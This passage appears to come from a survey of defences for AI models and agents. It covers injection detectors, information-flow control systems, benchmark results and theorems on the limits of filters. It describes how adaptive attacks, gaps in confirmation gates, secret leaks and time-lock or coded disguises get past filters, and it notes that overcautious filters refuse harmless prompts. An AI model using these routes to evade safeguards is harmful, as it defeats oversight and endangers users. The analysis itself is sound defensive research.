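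The probe did better, but its detection rate varied widely between models. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in a dataset of injections hidden in tool results when used with Llama-3.1-8B, but none of them with the smaller Qwen-3.5-2B.

Testing a detector on a dataset left out of training exposes it to unfamiliar attacks, but those attacks weren't designed to beat that detector, and Fomin warns that the test doesn't measure adversarial robustness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations of most had reported success rates near zero.

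### A payment that depends on where the address came from

Suppose Ana asks her assistant to pay her plumber's latest bill. The assistant can read her email, search her address book and send money. The plumber has emailed her a bill for £240. An attacker has also emailed her, claiming that the plumber has changed banks and giving a new account number.

A detector would have to recognise the attacker's email as a fraud. Information-flow control instead tracks where each piece of data came from. It gives everything from Ana and her address book the label 0, for trusted, and everything from an email the label 1, for untrusted. The labels then follow the data. If the assistant computes z from the values x₁, …, xₙ, then

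label(z) = max(label(x₁), …, label(xₙ)),

so a result is untrusted if any part of it is. The payment tool has one fixed rule, which is to send money only if the recipient's account number has the label 0.

| Source of the account number | Label | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's address book | 0 | pay |
| Ana types it herself | 0 | pay |
| The attacker's email | 1 | refuse |
| An honest email from a new plumber | 1 | refuse |

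Rewording the email doesn't help the attacker, because no wording turns an email into an address-book entry. The last row shows the rule's drawback, which is that an honest plumber's email gets the same label as an attacker's. Adjusting a threshold therefore can't let one through and stop the other.

The rule also leaves the amount unchecked. If someone altered the plumber's bill to read £2,400, the assistant would send that much to the right account. Whoever writes the policy has to think of this and add a cap or a request for Ana's approval.

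A different kind of label protects secrets by listing who may read each item. When items are combined, the label on the result lists only the people who may read all of them. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, a summary of both may go only to Bob and Carol. With these labels, even an injection that takes over the assistant can't make it send the summary to a stranger.

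### Planning without reading the email

Language models complicate this scheme because anything a model reads can affect anything it writes afterwards. Once Ana's assistant has read an email, the system has to label all the model's later output as untrusted, even an account number copied correctly from the address book, so the payment rule would refuse every payment.

Designers avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans the actions. One such system is FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues built at Microsoft and describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it and shows the planning model only a name for it. Ana's request would go as follows.

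1. The planning model looks up the plumber in the address book and sees the account number, which is trusted.
2. It fetches the recent emails but sees only the names email_1 and email_2.
3. It asks a second model, which has no tools, to find the amount in the plumber's bill. FIDES stores the answer as amount_1 and labels it untrusted.
4. It calls the payment tool with the account number and the name amount_1. FIDES checks the rule, fills in the amount and sends the money.

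An instruction in an email can still make the second model return the wrong amount, but that model can't set the recipient or call a tool.

CaMeL, another system from 2025, has its planning model write a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, records the origin of each value and checks the policy before each tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes CaMeL as a policy layer that doesn't need access to the language model's internals.

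Both designs work best when the planner can choose its actions without knowing what the untrusted data says. A request like "do today's tasks from my to-do list" doesn't allow this, because the list determines the actions. FIDES partly addresses the problem by letting the planner see a restricted reply from the second model, such as yes or no, or one item from a short menu. A yes-or-no reply carries at most one bit and a choice among eight items at most three, which leaves little room for a hidden instruction. But the limit applies to each reply, so twenty yes-or-no replies can together pick out one of about a million options, and even a single reply can cause harm if it decides whether a payment goes out.

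### What noninterference promises

A system has noninterference if no change to its untrusted inputs can change its trusted outputs. Even if an attacker replaced every email in Ana's inbox, the money would either go to the account in her address book or not be sent. For secrets, noninterference means that no change to the secret inputs can change what outsiders see.

This is a guarantee by construction, since it covers every possible email. The proof relies only on the program around the model and holds for any reply the model gives, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the model's size or its resistance to injections.

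FIDES gives a weaker guarantee for secrets, called explicit secrecy. The agent cannot copy secret data into a public message, but an observer may still learn something from which actions the agent takes. If an assistant books a meeting with a lawyer only when a confidential contract contains a certain clause, the booking reveals that the contract contains it. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because it would essentially forbid an agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading a secret.

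CaMeL has no comparable theorem. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports two leaks in how CaMeL tracks secrets. The first occurs when a program changes a public variable only if a secret condition is true. If the condition is false, the change never runs, so the variable doesn't get a secret label, but its unchanged value still reveals that the condition was false. Computer scientists have known about this problem since the 1970s. The second leak comes from the loop that restarts a program after an error. CaMeL doesn't track information through that loop, so each attempt can reveal one bit of the secret through whether the policy blocked it, and repeated attempts can reveal the whole secret.

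Garby and colleagues built LLMbda, a small programming language for agents, to close such gaps. Its interpreter labels every value and the running conversation with the model, and it stops the program if a secret condition is about to change something public. They prove noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. The proof assistant Lean checked each step of the proof, which covers the same interpreter that calls the model.

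Because a model's replies are random, the theorem compares probabilities. Like most such theorems, it does not rule out secrets affecting whether a program finishes.

| | Result A | Result B | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First secret | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Second secret | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The theorem requires that the larger figure for each result add up to no more than 100%. Here the sum is 60% + 30% = 90%, so the program passes. A short calculation shows what this permits. Write p and q for the two sets of probabilities. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half their difference, so the requirement becomes

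½ Σ|p − q| ≤ 1 − ½(Σp + Σq).

The left side is the statistical distance between the two sets of results, and the right side is the average chance of not finishing. In the example, the distance is 10% and the limit is 20%. For a program that always finishes, the limit is zero, so the secret can't affect the results.

LLMbda also has a command, endorse, that relabels an untrusted value as trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing data can't weaken the protection of secrets. Endorsing does, by design, weaken the protection against untrusted instructions.

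### What the rules cost

Researchers usually measure both the safety and the usefulness of such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that pairs 97 user tasks with injections hidden in the data that tools return. The tasks take place in four simulated settings (an office workspace, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack). The next table gives the share of the 16 banking tasks that each agent completed without an attack. Garby and colleagues ran the CaMeL tests themselves.

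| Agent | Model | Rules off | Rules on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| LLMbda agent | GPT-5.2 | not tested | 75.0% |
| LLMbda agent | MiMo-v2.5 | not tested | 64.6% |
| LLMbda agent without endorse | MiMo-v2.5 | not tested | 54.2% |

Averaged over the four settings, the ordinary agent with GPT-4o completed 84% of tasks without rules and 42% with them, while FIDES completed 50% with them. Hiding untrusted text therefore recovered some of the lost tasks, but switching from an unprotected agent to FIDES would still lower the completion rate by about 34 percentage points. When Costa and colleagues used the reasoning model o1, which handled the stored names better, FIDES's lead over an ordinary agent under the same rules doubled from 8 points to 16.

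Garby and colleagues conclude that their agent matches CaMeL run without rules. With 16 tasks, the 95% intervals extend about 20 points either side of each figure, so the test could easily miss a substantial difference. They did not test their own agent with the rules off, so it is unknown how much the rules lower its score in total. Removing endorse lowered its score by about 10 points with MiMo-v2.5 and 12.5 with a third model, Qwen3.7-plus.

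The attack results look much better. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against the ordinary agent without rules and none against FIDES with rules. In Garby and colleagues' tests, two of 1,296 attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded. Five of 622 completed attacks succeeded against CaMeL with its rules off, and none of 588 succeeded with them on.

CaMeL's separation of planning from reading provided most of the protection against these attacks. Its rules stopped the few that remained but lowered usefulness by about 30 points. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an injection, the attack needs tools or files that would never appear in a sensible plan for the user's task. Separation alone is not enough, however. In two of the five successful attacks, the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file, and the planning model wrote a loop that would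 carry out whatever instructions the file contained.

These results are limited by AgentDojo's use of fixed attack texts. An adaptive attacker can't change a label by rewording an injection, but could look for a tool with no check or a request that leads the planner to endorse something. To get a clear baseline, Costa and colleagues also labelled a data field as untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's injections used it. A real operator doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

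### Two zeros on one testbed

*The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) compares two pairs of defences that had the same attack success rate on one testbed but different rates on another. The structural pair is a confirmation gate, which refuses high-risk actions unless the platform itself has recorded the user's approval, and a parameter sandbox, which limits the details of each action, for instance by allowing only known recipients. The behavioural pair is a prompt that tells the model to ignore instructions in outside content and a filter that looks for keywords such as "transfer" and "delete".

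On Yin's own testbed, none of 360 attacks succeeded against either pair, while 33.3% succeeded without a defence. With the structural pair, the model proposed the harmful action in about half of the attacks, and the gate blocked it every time. With the behavioural pair, the model mostly didn't propose the action, or proposed it without the details needed to carry it out. The behavioural pair also prevented all 20 harmless tasks, while the structural pair allowed all 20.

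Yin then moved both pairs to AgentDojo's banking tasks, with four families of attack and 576 attempts per defence.

| Defence | Successful attacks | Rate (95% interval) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 4.3% (3.0–6.3%) | 86.6% |
| Behavioural pair | 11 | 1.9% (1.1–3.4%) | 87.7% |
| Structural pair | 3 | 0.5% (0.2–1.5%) | 79.7% |

Yin takes this as evidence that a result of zero successful attacks depends on the setting if it comes from the model's behaviour, but holds throughout its stated scope if it comes from the system's structure. This is plausible, but the figures support it only weakly. A two-sided test of 11 successes against 3 gives p = 0.056. Yin also found 11 attacks that the benchmark's checks had missed, which is a large number relative to the totals of 3, 11 and 25.

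Outside the banking tasks, the structural pair was not significantly better than no defence. On the travel tasks, attacks succeeded in 4.1% of attempts with the pair and 4.6% with no defence. The corresponding rates were 0.4% and 0.3% on the workspace tasks, and 8.8% and 7.9% on the Slack tasks. The gate used a fixed list of approved recipients, which suits a bank customer with a few regular payees better than an office worker who writes to new people every day.

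The structural pair stopped all 16 cases in Yin's third testbed, but with so few cases, a defence that fails 17% of the time would also stop them all about one time in 20.

Yin, the study's only author, built the first testbed and the defences. Yin also sorts 22 defences by the source of their guarantees, and language models of the same family, rather than people, checked this sorting. Yin wrote down 16 predictions about how particular defences would fail but reports on only 12.

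### Where a rule has a gap

In banking, all three successful attacks on the structural pair changed the user's password. The gate flagged password changes as high-risk, but its rule compared recipients with the approved list. A password change has no recipient, so the rule let it through.

Yin found a similar gap in the email rule. The gate looked for fields with singular names such as "recipient", but AgentDojo's email tool calls its field "recipients", so the gate never checked an email address. The rule works as written and raises no error, just as a monotonic malware filter does when its list of changes is incomplete.

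On the travel tasks, a gate with a fuller list of fields blocked 29 calls, but only one was an attack. The other 28 were legitimate emails to the user's wife. A stricter gate blocked any high-risk call it couldn't check. It stopped every attack that used a tool, but the share of tasks completed fell to 54.6%, from 76.4% without a defence.

### Harm inside the permitted actions

A proof about where data may flow doesn't establish whether a permitted action is wise. The parameter sandbox, which Yin classes as a structural defence, let through 6.7% of the fixed attacks and 20% of the adaptive ones when used alone. The harmful actions met every restriction on recipients and format.

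Siu, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* that restrictions of this kind fall short because the same command to delete a file can be routine cleanup or sabotage, depending on who asked for it and why. Labels can record who supplied an instruction, but deciding whether deleting the file serves the user's purpose requires understanding that purpose. Siu and colleagues represent this decision with idealised functions that they don't claim anyone can implement perfectly. If a designer uses a language model to make the decision, the system again depends on a learned judge.

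The LLMbda agent already contains such a judge, because its planning model decides when to endorse untrusted data. The planner decides before it receives any of that data, so an attacker's text can't influence the decision, but it can still endorse data too readily. In both successful attacks on the agent, the user asked it to read a file and make the payment described there. The planner endorsed the file's contents, which the attacker had replaced with a different payment request.

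The theorem held in both runs because it allows for endorsement. Without endorse, the agent blocked this attack, but it would also have refused to pay an honest bill from the same file. Garby and colleagues think information-flow control cannot solve this case, and they note that CaMeL's threat model also excludes it.

In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user asks the agent to pay rent to a new landlord, whose account number is the one the attacker uses elsewhere in the benchmark. If Yin's gate approves that account, the injections that send money there also get through, and if it doesn't, the landlord goes unpaid.

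### How much work fits inside a provable policy

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether an agent can choose its actions without seeing the untrusted data. By their percentages, the agent needs to see the data in 2 of the 40 workspace tasks, 2 of the 20 travel tasks, 7 of the 16 banking tasks and 9 of the 21 Slack tasks. With a perfect planning model, FIDES should complete the other 77 tasks under their rules, or 79% of the total. It completed 50% with GPT-4o. The gap is mostly due to the model's skill, so better models should reduce it.

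Better models won't help with a task that requires a forbidden flow of data. The system could ask the user to approve each exception, but Costa and colleagues warn that people who see too many requests stop reading them. It could also allow only recipients that the user named in the original request. Yin checked the 20 travel tasks and found that only three named the recipients.

Researchers wrote AgentDojo's tasks for a benchmark, so the 79% may not carry over to the work people give agents. Provable rules could cover nearly all of that work, with modest drawbacks, if most of it resembles the workspace tasks. If it is more like the banking tasks, operators will regularly face requests that no fixed rule can grant safely. It is not yet clear which set of tasks it resembles more.

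## Theorems about what filters cannot do

Certificates for text filters cover only narrow kinds of change, and rules with provable guarantees for agents block some legitimate requests. Several theorems bear on whether better methods could remove these shortcomings. They concern the geometry of errors, what any algorithm can decide, and how much computation a filter can do compared with the model it guards.

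### A small miss rate on a large sphere

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018; first titled *Adversarial Spheres*) proves that in one simple setting, almost every harmful input lies close to one that the classifier misses.

Their data are points on two spheres with the same centre, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.3, in n dimensions. The classifier has to say which sphere a point is on. Suppose the points on the inner sphere are the harmful inputs, and the classifier misses a share μ of them. The average distance from a random harmful point to the nearest missed one is then at most about

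Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n,

where Φ⁻¹ is the same inverse normal function as in randomised smoothing. With a miss rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. Two random points on the same sphere are about √2, or 1.41, apart, as *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) notes. An attacker who starts from a typical harmful input therefore has to move it only about 7% of the distance to another random one.

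The proof first identifies the arrangement that keeps the missed points as far as possible, on average, from the rest. This is a cap, the region around a pole that a flat cut slices off. In three dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface starts at a height of 0.98, close to the pole. In 500 dimensions, the height of a random point is roughly normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√500, or 0.045, so nearly all the points are close to the equator, and a cap with 1% of them starts at a height of about 0.10.

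Lowering the miss rate raises the bound very slowly. At a miss rate of one in a million, the bound is still only about 0.21. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network that made no errors on 10 million random points from each sphere, but a deliberate search found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18.

The theorem makes no assumptions about how the classifier works, but it doesn't apply to one that never makes a mistake. Such a classifier is easy to write by hand for these spheres, since it only has to compare a point's distance from the centre with 1.15.

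Natural data also need not behave like a sphere, which extends equally in all directions. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, varies mostly along a few directions, so a classifier's errors could in principle lie at the far end of one of them. Gilmer and colleagues constructed such an error set, which contains 1% of the images and is 6.59 away from an image on average. An ordinary neural network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away, so geometry alone doesn't explain why that network was so easy to fool.

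*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a related bound for any number of classes on a sphere, whatever the shape of the boundaries between them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the sphere bound "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible". The bound is even less informative about prompts, which have no distance measure that tracks meaning.

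### Deciding what a program will do

Even with unlimited computing power, a filter could not apply some policies correctly in every case. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

No filter can correctly tell, for every program, whether it ever deletes its user's files. For any calculation C, one can write a program that carries out C without touching the files and then deletes them. This program deletes the files exactly when C finishes, so a perfect filter could be used to determine whether C finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this for every calculation. Language models write programs, so the same limit applies to a filter that judges their replies by what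 the code does.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) considers models that can produce every possible text. It shows that a filter can block every forbidden text and no permitted ones exactly when some algorithm can decide whether the policy permits any given text. If no such algorithm exists, every filter that blocks all forbidden texts also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

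| Policy | Can a filter enforce it without error? |
|---|---|
| No phrase from a fixed list | Yes |
| No false statement of arithmetic | No |
| No program that ever performs a harmful action | No |
| No program that performs one in its first 1,000 steps | Yes, by running it for 1,000 steps |
| Any policy, for replies up to a fixed length | Yes, in principle |

The last row covers every real chatbot. A length limit makes the number of possible replies finite, so a complete list of correct verdicts exists, even if no general method can produce it. For replies of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, the list would have about 10^4,699 entries. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. They point to malware detection as a sign that judging programs remains hard in practice.

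Amer and colleagues extend the result to messages that lead a recipient to do harm, but only for a recipient who follows any instructions exactly and has unlimited time and memory. They note that this "is not a theorem about persuasion".

### Coded replies and harmless parts

Glukhov and colleagues have another argument that does cover replies of limited length. If the model can write in a secret code that the user may know, any innocent-looking reply could be an encoded forbidden text. A filter that sees only the reply and doesn't know the code can't tell which replies are encoded, so to block every encoded forbidden text it would have to block every reply.

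The proof allows any code, including one in which "good morning" stands for an entire forbidden recipe, but a user with that codebook already has the recipe. Codes with a short rule are more dangerous because they can carry text the user doesn't yet have, but their output usually looks odd enough for a filter to block it. Glukhov and colleagues also say that the strict result doesn't cover filters that read the prompt and reply together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does.

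A filter can also judge every reply correctly and still fail to prevent harm. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, consists largely of functions that ordinary software also needs. Someone could ask for these functions in separate conversations and assemble them afterwards. Even a filter that permits only two different replies lets a user extract a text one bit at a time, if nothing blocks the requests. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 conversations.

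An attacker who extracts a text in parts from separate replies has to know how the parts fit together, which may be most of the difficulty. If the parts are single letters, anyone who can put them in the right order already knows the text. Glukhov and colleagues recommend access controls and user monitoring, since an operator who looks across conversations may notice a pattern that no single reply reveals.

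### A filter with less time than its model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers filters that have less computing time than the model they guard. Its main tool is the time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve.

The best-known puzzle starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can skip most of the work. With n = 7 × 11 = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. Someone who knows the primes can instead divide 2^10 = 1,024 by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and compute 2^4 = 16.

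Cryptographers believe that if the primes are large, anyone who doesn't know them has to do the squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help. Nobody has proved this, and the theorems hold only if it is true.

If an attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle, a model with time for t squarings can read it but a filter with far less time can't. The attack in the proof also hides the puzzle by using it in place of the random choices that a text generator makes anyway, so the prompts read like ordinary ones.

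The theorem for prompt filters starts from any model M that takes about t steps per token and any generator G of harmless prompts with enough variety. It states that there are an attack generator G′, which takes about as long as G, and a model M′, which is moderately slower than M, with three properties:

- For each harmful request m in a given set, M′ responds to the disguised prompt G′(m) almost exactly as M responds to m.
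- On nearly all of G's harmless prompts, M′ behaves exactly like M.
- No filter that takes far fewer than t^ε steps can tell the prompts of G′(m) from those of G, except with a small advantage. Here ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1.

A filter this fast that blocks the attack prompts must therefore block harmless prompts almost as often.

The size of the compute gap depends on ε, which the theorem doesn't specify. If ε were one half and t were a trillion, the theorem would cover only filters with far fewer than a million steps, so it wouldn't apply to a filter with a tenth of the model's steps. A smaller gap might be enough if the squarings must be done one after another, but the formal result doesn't establish that.

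The conference version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) compares the filter Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion parameters, with much larger models such as GPT-5. Operators prefer small filters because large ones add delay and cost. But the puzzle tests how many steps a program can take in sequence, and a small filter can take as many as a large model if the operator gives it enough time.

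### Harm that a reply conceals

The theorem for filters that check replies doesn't need a compute gap between the filter and the model. For any model M with varied enough replies and any measure of harm H, it states that there are a model M′ and a measure H′ such that:

- replies in which M′ has hidden a harmful request m are about as harmful by H′, or more so, as M's replies to m are by H;
- H and H′ agree on almost all of M's replies;
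- no filter with a running time below 2^(ελ) can tell the harmful replies of M′ from ordinary replies of M, where λ sets the size of the puzzle.

This rules out even filters that run longer than the model. However, H′ exists only for the proof. It counts an ordinary-looking reply as harmful because the reply contains a hidden puzzle that takes about 2^λ steps to solve. A human recipient couldn't solve it either, so the reply would give them no forbidden information.

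Ball and colleagues compare H′ to nature, which eventually reveals the effects of a plan that nobody could assess in advance, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They also note that the theorem holds with easier puzzles, although it then covers only faster filters. That version seems closer to real misuse, since someone who receives a reply can study it for months, while a chatbot's filter has to decide almost immediately. They acknowledge that a filter for replies is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

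They prove several variants under other assumptions. In the table, "any efficient filter" means any filter whose running time grows no faster than some power of the problem size.

| What the filter does | What the proof constructs | Filters that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks prompts | a model that solves hidden puzzles | those much faster than the model | time-lock puzzles are secure |
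| Checks prompts | a model that shares a secret key with the attacker | any efficient filter | one-way functions exist |
| Checks replies | a model and a measure of harm | any efficient filter | time-lock puzzles are secure |
| Rewrites prompts | a model that shares a secret key with the attacker | any efficient filter | a hidden watermark survives the rewriting |

### How far the theorems reach

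Ball and colleagues accept that M′ is a contrived model. In the 2026 version, they reply that an outside body such as a regulator needs a filter that works for every model, without access to the model's internals, so a single counterexample is enough. This is a good answer for a regulator that has to approve a model it doesn't trust. It matters less to a company that filters its own model and has no reason to think it solves hidden puzzles. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the results when it says they should "always hold for any filter-based alignment system", because the theorem proves only that some models defeat these filters.

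The theory has inspired attacks on real systems. Quanta Magazine describes how researchers got forbidden answers from several commercial chatbots by disguising requests in a form that the model could decode and the filter could not. A filter can stop these attacks by refusing everything it can't decode, since both the disguised text and the instructions for decoding it are visible to the filter. This policy wouldn't catch the prompts in the theorem because they look ordinary, but only a specially built model would decode the hidden request. The theorem would directly threaten an existing chatbot only if someone had a prompt that looks ordinary to the filter but that an unmodified model can decode.

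A filter that refuses whatever looks strange can also refuse harmless prompts that contain unfamiliar code, raw data or rare languages. Amer and colleagues argue that such refusals can do harm, for instance if a security tool rejects an unusual approach that someone needs to recognise a vulnerability.

The theorem about prompts applies only to filters outside the model. Anthropic's probe works on the model's activations, where a disguised request might be detectable once the model has decoded it. A classifier that reads the reply may also catch an answer in plain language, however well the attacker disguised the question. The theorem doesn't rule out either approach, but neither is guaranteed to work.

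Many narrower properties can still be proved. Engineers have proved an operating-system kernel correct, although no algorithm can decide correctness for every program. Monotonic classifiers and information-flow control work because their designers build a property into the system, which doesn't require deciding what an arbitrary text means. The corner check of Kezins and colleagues gives an exact result for a guardrail's final layer.

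Amer and colleagues add an example that resembles the rules for agents. No filter can read any given program and always predict whether it will send a payment. A monitor that sees each action before it happens can block payments without blocking other actions. But if the forbidden action is delivering text with a certain meaning, the monitor has to judge the text and faces the same problem as the filter.

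### From worst cases to error rates

Even when a policy is undecidable, some filter can enforce it with an arbitrarily low average error rate. Amer and colleagues prove that for any distribution of texts and any small δ, some finite set contains all but a share δ of the texts that occur. A filter that passes only the permitted texts in that set would never pass a forbidden text, and would block a permitted one with probability below δ. Building it would require labeling the whole set correctly, which is hopeless for ordinary conversation.

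An attacker doesn't draw texts from that distribution. Suppose a share α of uses comes from attackers, each attack succeeds with probability σ (the attack success rate), and each success costs at least L. The expected loss per use is then at least ασL, however rarely the filter errs in ordinary use. If one use in a million comes from an attacker, 1% of attacks succeed, and a success costs $1 billion, the expected loss is $10 per use. None of the theorems gives a value of σ for a deployed system.

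Dutt (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, measured how the rate of harmful outputs changes as filters get more computing power. The rate fell and then levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter tested. Limits like those in Ball and colleagues' theorem could produce this pattern, but so could ordinary errors in what the filter has learned, which extra computing power wouldn't correct.

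An experiment in Ball and colleagues' 2026 version suggests how to distinguish between the two explanations. They sent 1,097 jailbreak prompts to two small filters, first in plain text and then in several disguised forms.

| Filter | Plain prompts let through | Most let through in any disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 34% | 88% |
| ShieldGemma | 79% | 92% |

The most effective disguise raised the miss rate by 54 percentage points for Llama Guard 2 but only about 12 for ShieldGemma, which missed most of the prompts even without a disguise. The 54-point increase does not necessarily reflect a lack of computing power, since Llama Guard 2 might be able to undo the disguise if trained to.

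Researchers could test this by training filters of several sizes to decode disguised text, giving each one more and more time, and measuring how many attacks still get through. If the miss rate falls steadily as the filter's computing power approaches the model's, the compute gap constrains deployed systems. If it levels off early, the remaining misses have another cause. The test would also need to count how many disguised prompts the model answers, because a request that neither the filter nor the model can read does no harm.

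The other theorems would need different measurements. For geometry, researchers could measure how far a typical harmful prompt is from the nearest one that the filter misses, and compare that with the greatest distance possible at the same miss rate. Gilmer and colleagues made this kind of comparison for MNIST, but doing it for prompts would first require a distance that reflects meaning. For undecidability, researchers could sample the requests that a filter misses and count how many are harmful only because of what a program does when it runs.
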